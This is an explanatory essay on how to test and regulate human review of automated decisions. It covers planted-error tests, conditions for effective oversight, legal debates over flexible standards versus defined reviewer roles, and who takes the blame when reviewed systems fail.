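A planted-error test is a quicker way to check whether reviewers catch mistakes. The organisation takes cases for which independent experts have already settled the right answer, makes the automated output wrong in some of them, and gives reviewers all the cases as ordinary work. It then counts how many planted errors they correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Software testers plant faults in a similar way, and nuclear reactor operators practise on simulated emergencies.

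Suppose reviewers catch 27 of 60 planted errors, a detection rate of 45%. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60), or about 6.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is roughly 32% to 58%. The organisation can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss many errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether they catch more than half. Halving the width of the interval would take about 240 planted errors. If ten reviewers handled six errors each, the organisation would also learn very little about any one of them.

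The test also needs many unchanged cases. If reviewers wrongly override none of 100, their true rate of wrong overrides could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, they would introduce 27 errors into the 900 correct outputs in the earlier example, offsetting more than half of Reviewer A's 45 corrections.

Running the test with and without the machine's output shows what the output adds. In Gan and Gan's model, when two sources of evidence are independent, the square of their joint *d′* equals the sum of the squares of their separate *d′* values. A person who scores 1.6 alone and a machine that scores 2.5 alone should therefore reach about 3.0 together. A lower joint score suggests that both scores rest on the same evidence, or that the person is deferring to the machine.

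Organisations need to repeat the test, because reviewers may lose skills they no longer practise. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found a growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

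### What a planted-error test can miss

Reviewers may learn to recognise test cases, for example if the planted errors are unusually obvious or always arrive on the first Monday of the month. Their score then measures how well they spot tests. Telling staff that tests happen, but not when, may make them more careful with every case, which is good for the people affected as long as real cases and test cases look the same.

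A reviewer's score depends largely on which errors the test contains. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures would have looked far better than they were on a test made up of typing mistakes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, but they are often there to notice what a file leaves out, such as a flooded kitchen or a dentist's appointment, and a test that only inserts mistakes would not show whether they do.

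Some decisions have no settled right answer. Experts may disagree about whether an applicant deserves a hardship payment, and an organisation that tests its reviewers only on cases where experts agree leaves out the difficult ones. DWP avoids this problem by treating its reviewers' decisions as correct when it evaluates the advances model, but that evaluation cannot detect the reviewers' mistakes.

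A partial solution is to give the same files to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers. If the question is factual and they disagree on 20% of cases, at least one in ten of their decisions must be wrong. If the decision is discretionary, both answers may be reasonable, but applicants should still know that the result depends on who reviews the file.

Planting errors in live cases is hard to justify because a real person could lose a month's benefit if the reviewer misses a false refusal. The organisation can use closed or invented cases instead, or intercept the planted outputs before they take effect. Even then, reviewers spend time on test files while real people wait. If managers can discipline staff for a low score on six cases, reviewers also have a reason to override anything that looks suspicious, and the false-override rate will rise.

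### Evidence for the four conditions

A planted-error test can show that reviewers miss errors, but it may not show why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes the four conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues cite. These conditions can help an auditor find the cause. The table adds evidence an auditor could ask for.

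| Condition | What it means for a reviewer | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Can take an action that changes the outcome | A live demonstration of an override; a sample of overrides followed through to the final decision |
| Epistemic access (access to information) | Knows enough about the case, the system and the available options | The screen the reviewer sees; decision records with missing fields; detection rates for different kinds of error |
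| Self-control | Can choose what to do, stay attentive and carry it out | Caseloads and shift lengths; review times; detection rates early and late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to do the job properly | Bonus and appraisal criteria; the reviewer's other duties; what happened to staff who overrode the system |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person intervene, such as a stop button that does not work. An auditor should therefore press the button and check what happens. Time pressure can undermine a reviewer's power to change the outcome as well as their attention, for example if the override option disappears after a moment.

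Fitting intentions are the hardest to audit, because nobody can inspect a motive and few reviewers would admit to not caring. The auditor can instead look at what the organisation rewards. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to recruit the best candidates and also prevent unfair treatment, two duties that can conflict.

The reviewer's own answer, recorded before the machine's appears, is another useful piece of evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how often reviewers record an answer first and how often they disagree with the machine. An auditor could also count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong output, which would be direct evidence of automation bias.

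Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough for a human overseer, because the requirements differ between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. An auditor can therefore use the conditions to find weaknesses, but not to set a pass mark.

The conditions also affect who deserves blame for a mistake. On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If an organisation cannot show that its reviewer had all three, it has a weak case for blaming the reviewer for failing to stop a wrong decision.

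## How much should the law specify?

An auditor can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses, but someone has to decide how many are too many. Lawmakers could leave "meaningful" as a flexible standard or define the reviewer's job. They could also require organisations to prove that their oversight works before relying on it, or protect people mainly by improving the automated systems.

### The case for a flexible standard

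Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A rule specifies in advance what people must do, while a standard leaves someone to judge afterwards whether they complied. "Meaningful human involvement" is a standard, and the argument for keeping it is that no single rule would suit a bail judge, a loan officer and a clerk checking punctuation.

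A legal minimum review time could give people with complicated cases a worse review. Suppose a reviewer has 500 minutes for 100 files. Eighty are simple and need one minute each, and 20 are hard and need 20 minutes each, so the work takes 480 minutes. If the law required at least five minutes per file, the simple files would take 400 minutes, leaving only five for each hard one unless the employer hired more staff. A required average would avoid this, but the right average would differ from one office to the next.

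Fixed numbers also encourage box-ticking, because reviewers can meet them without examining the files. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say much more about the human role, but even they accept that flexible rules often suit algorithmic systems better than rigid ones.

### When organisations define compliance

The main objection to a flexible standard is that the organisations it regulates may end up deciding what it means. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, described how this happened with civil rights law in the workplace. She called the process "legal endogeneity", because part of the law's content comes from inside the organisations that must obey it. In outline:

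1. A legislature bans discrimination without saying what an employer must do to comply.
2. Employers, advised by lawyers and personnel managers, adopt visible measures such as written policies and grievance procedures.
3. The measures spread until they look like what any responsible employer does, whether or not they reduce discrimination.
4. Employees take the measures as a sign of fairness, and fewer of them sue.
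5. Courts accept the measures as evidence of compliance without looking closely at whether they work.

The early steps fit human review well. "Meaningful" is vague, and deployers have responded with training courses, manuals and certificates, but a manager may still never open the red files. The fourth step fits less well, since rejected applicants often stay silent because nobody told them automation was involved, not because a review policy reassured them.

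The evidence on the last step is mixed. The first Amsterdam ruling on Uber and the 2025 Viennese ruling on the jobseeker algorithm gave weight to a review team or to written controls, but the Amsterdam appeal court and the ICO looked at what reviewers actually did. There are too few rulings to say which approach will prevail, and Edelman's theory concerns habits that courts develop over decades.

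The EU's AI Act goes further than the theory in one respect. It makes a form of deference compulsory by creating a presumption in favour of providers that follow a harmonised standard. Industry experts help to write these standards. If the standard for human oversight turns out to be a checklist, an authority would have to overcome the presumption to challenge a system that passes the checklist.

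A defender of flexible standards can reply that detailed rules are no safer from this process. An employer can meet a rule about training hours without training anyone well, just as it can with a vague duty to train. On this view, courts should ask for results, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and a flexible standard already lets them do so. This works only if someone brings a case and the judge is willing to check whether practice matches the manual.

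### Saying what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues think that lawmakers usually go wrong earlier, by adding a person to an automated process without deciding what the person should achieve. The underlying mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", is to assume that a flexible human will make up for a rigid machine. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", such as a well-known one drawn up in 1951 for air traffic control, which gave routine tasks to machines and improvisation to people. Combining a person and a machine creates a new system with faults of its own, and the person may slow the machine down without correcting it.

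Adding a human reviewer may achieve little, as the case of Michigan's unemployment agency shows. Its MiDAS software accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure exactly how much reviewers helped. In response to a class action, the state promised that a person would review every fraud finding, but a process that wrongly accuses people nearly half the time even with review needs other changes too.

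A human can also disable a safeguard. The captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* distrusted a new navigation system that kept failing, so he took the seemingly prudent step of running it in manual mode. This switched off protections against one crew member unknowingly taking over the steering from another. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

Crootof and colleagues therefore think the law should state the human's role, because each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision only needs to understand how the machine reached it. The table applies this approach to the council that refuses hardship payments to people who score below 40.

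| Purpose of the human | What the rule would require | What an inspector would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting errors | Information the software lacks, time to use it and power to change the result | Whether decisions are more accurate with the reviewer than without |
| Protecting dignity | A chance for each refused applicant to put their case to someone who listens and can act on it | Whether applicants were heard, even if the result stayed the same |
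| Taking responsibility | A named person who controlled the decision and must answer for it | Whether that person could have prevented the refusal |

If the purpose of review is to correct errors, the council could assign its reviewers to the files where they help most and leave the rest to the software. If the purpose is to protect dignity, reviewing only some files would be unacceptable, because everyone refused has the same claim to be heard. If the purpose is to establish responsibility, the rule might not concern the reviewer at all. The manager who chose the cut-off of 40 arguably decided more of the refusals than the officer who applied it, so the letter should name the manager.

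Once lawmakers have chosen a purpose, they must still decide how much detail to add. American safety regulators have tried three levels. Rail rules limit displays to seven colours and require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Nuclear regulations require control rooms to reflect the latest research on human performance, and leave the detail to 563 pages of guidelines. The guidance for medical devices is looser because the devices and their users vary so much. It calls for controls that are "logical and intuitive to use".

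Crootof and colleagues concede that such demanding rules may not be worth their cost where nobody's life is at risk. Detailed rules may also suit railways better than other settings, because train cabs resemble one another far more than benefits offices, recruitment departments and banks do. Legislators may also disagree about the purpose of human review. Some may want it to catch errors and others to save jobs, and a vague clause lets both groups vote for it.

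Crootof and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the deployer, not the legislature, declares the human reviewer's role. An honest, well-supported declaration could lead to lighter supervision, while a false one could lead to a fine or count against the deployer in court. Inspectors would then have a claim to test, which most current laws don't give them. But deployers would tend to declare whichever role was cheapest to fill, so the law would need to exclude some choices. For example, a benefits agency should not be able to declare that its reviewers' only role is to explain refusals.

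### Proof before use

Green doubts that a better job description would be enough. Of the 41 policies in his survey, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that a human keeps discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that these three approaches share two flaws.

Green argues that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. The policies can also be contradictory. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court accepted a risk score partly because it had not determined the sentence. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a decision, and that if it does change decisions, a stronger safeguard than a judge's discretion is needed.

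The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. An agency that can make both claims takes credit for the software's successes and blames the human adviser for its failures.

Green would make public agencies justify a high-stakes system before using it. The agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the software is. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable tests show the software to be. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is reliable, software can make most of the decisions. If only one of these conditions holds, people should decide alone unless a study shows that the software improves their decisions. If neither holds, people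 should decide alone.

If an arrangement combines people and software, the agency would test them together. It would start with quick, cheap experiments on members of the public, repeat the promising ones with the staff who will do the job, and keep monitoring after launch. It would publish the results, which would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval before city departments can use surveillance technology.

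The expense would fall hardest on small agencies, although Green limits the requirement to high-stakes uses. The comparison should include the cost of a failed system. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to a news report that Crootof and colleagues cite. Few experiments would cost as much, but most systems do not fail as badly as Michigan's MiDAS, so an agency cannot be sure that an experiment would save it money.

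Deciding who should judge the evidence is harder. The agency that wants the system and the vendor that wants to sell it would run the tests. Councillors may not know what a false-override rate is, and voters may approve software that treats an unpopular group harshly. Green acknowledges that public participation in such decisions is still an open problem. An independent laboratory could run the tests instead, leaving councillors to decide whether the results are good enough, which is closer to the kind of judgement they were elected to make.

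The tests may also mislead. Staff at the Allegheny hotline seem to have resisted wrong scores partly because they had heard the caller, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A trial with volunteers could therefore lead an agency to reject an arrangement that would have worked. It could also lead the agency to approve one that fails once reviewers have 400 files a day, unless the trial uses the workload the agency plans to impose.

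Green's proposal covers government. No elected body approves a bank's scoring system, so a version for the private sector would need a regulator to take the council's place.

### Whether the right should be to a human at all

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers, mainly in relation to governments, four possible grounds for the right that many of these laws try to secure: that people are more accurate than machines, that the affected person should be able to take part and hear reasons, that the state owes everyone a reasoned and individual decision, and that human decisions have wider benefits for society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision.

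On accuracy, he argues that machines often make fewer errors at the tasks they can do. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped it and returned to human judgement, which found far fewer defective pipes. On the wider benefits, he accepts that officials may trust machines too much, but thinks regular audits would be more dependable than waiting for individuals to complain. The Dutch survey supports this, since many people who received an unexplained adverse decision never complained.

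Huq bases his treatment of individual decisions on a thought experiment. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of that statistic. A friend believes it because she can see the screen. Both may be right, but only the friend would have noticed if the screen had been another colour. Huq concludes that punishing people on statistical grounds deters nobody, because the punishment does not depend on what they did. He adds that deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's, and that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions.

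Robodebt suggests that the individual also has a stake. Its averaging gave the same answer whether someone had worked while on benefits or earned nothing, much like the absent owner's guess, although it was not machine learning. A person accused of owing money can reasonably demand evidence that would have been different if they owed nothing.

Huq would exclude machines from decisions for which there is too little data, nothing suitable to measure, or an ethical judgement to make. For other decisions, he tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The machine would have to be trained on sound data, meet the industry's usual standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He adds that people may sometimes prefer a machine. Welfare claimants, for example, often face stigma and might find it less humiliating to deal with software than with an official.

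Deciding what counts as well calibrated is difficult. Suppose software predicts who will miss a court date in two groups of 1,000 people. In Group A, 500 people will miss their date, and in Group B, 200 will. In each group, the software flags 80% of the people who will miss their date, and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
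| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of reliable people flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A flag is equally predictive in both groups, which is one sense of fairness. But reliable people are four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. Huq recognises this conflict and correctly notes that returning to human judges would not remove it. But a court enforcing the right he proposes would still have to choose which kind of equality the law protects.

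A well-calibrated system can also be wrong about one person. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. An audit might have found that the software was accurate overall and left her without assistance. The natural reply is to audit the system and also provide a person whom someone like Taylor can reach. That concedes a narrower right to a human, at least for correcting facts.

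### Who takes the blame

The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and, as Crootof and colleagues add, the people who designed or bought it.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself with an employee at the wheel. Chiodo and colleagues report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, about as long as a person needs to react. The driver was partly to blame for looking away, allegedly at a phone. But only the driver faced criminal liability, even though Uber had designed a job that consisted of doing nothing for long periods and then reacting instantly.

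Office work can produce the same result. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A flexible standard does little to prevent reviewers from being blamed for decisions they could not control, and may make the problem worse. The training records and written authority that help a deployer show meaningful review also help it argue that the reviewer should have known better. Specifying the reviewer's role helps if the law ties responsibility to control, but a rule that merely requires a named person would assign blame without giving that person any control.

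Green's proposal would shift the most blame from staff to leaders. Leaders who adopted a system without evidence that staff could oversee it could not blame staff for failing to do so, although reviewers would still be responsible for their own carelessness. Under Huq's approach, there would often be no reviewer to blame. That protects employees, but it helps the person affected by the decision only if the organisation is liable instead.

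Chiodo and colleagues want courts to divide liability. They point to British cases in which workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. A court could divide responsibility between a reviewer, a deployer and a provider in the same way. But influence over a decision is harder to measure than exposure. Chiodo and colleagues also favour closer cooperation between person and machine, though they admit this makes it harder to trace which of them caused a failure.

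### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are factual, and researchers could settle them. They could count how often courts accept a review policy without asking for results, which would test Edelman's last step. They could compare offices with and without a minimum review time to see whether reviewers read more or just wait. Green and Huq both rely on claims about how well people perform alongside machines, and the studies so far suggest that this depends on what information the reviewer has that the machine lacks.

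Other disputes would remain even with perfect evidence. Suppose a trial showed beyond doubt that hearing from refused applicants made a council's decisions slightly less accurate. Someone who wants humans involved to catch errors should then drop the hearings, but someone who thinks people are owed a hearing could keep them and accept the extra mistakes, though they would have to explain this to the applicants who lost money as a result. No experiment can settle how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful payment, or which of the two kinds of equality in the court-date example matters more.

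Nobody has good evidence for most systems in use today, and what to do without it is partly a question of values too. Green would assume that oversight fails until the agency proves otherwise, so an agency that wants to rely on it would have to wait for that proof. Huq thinks it is too early to assume that human decisions are better overall, so he would not let people insist on having a person decide. A council choosing software next month has to adopt one of these starting points, or another, before the studies exist.
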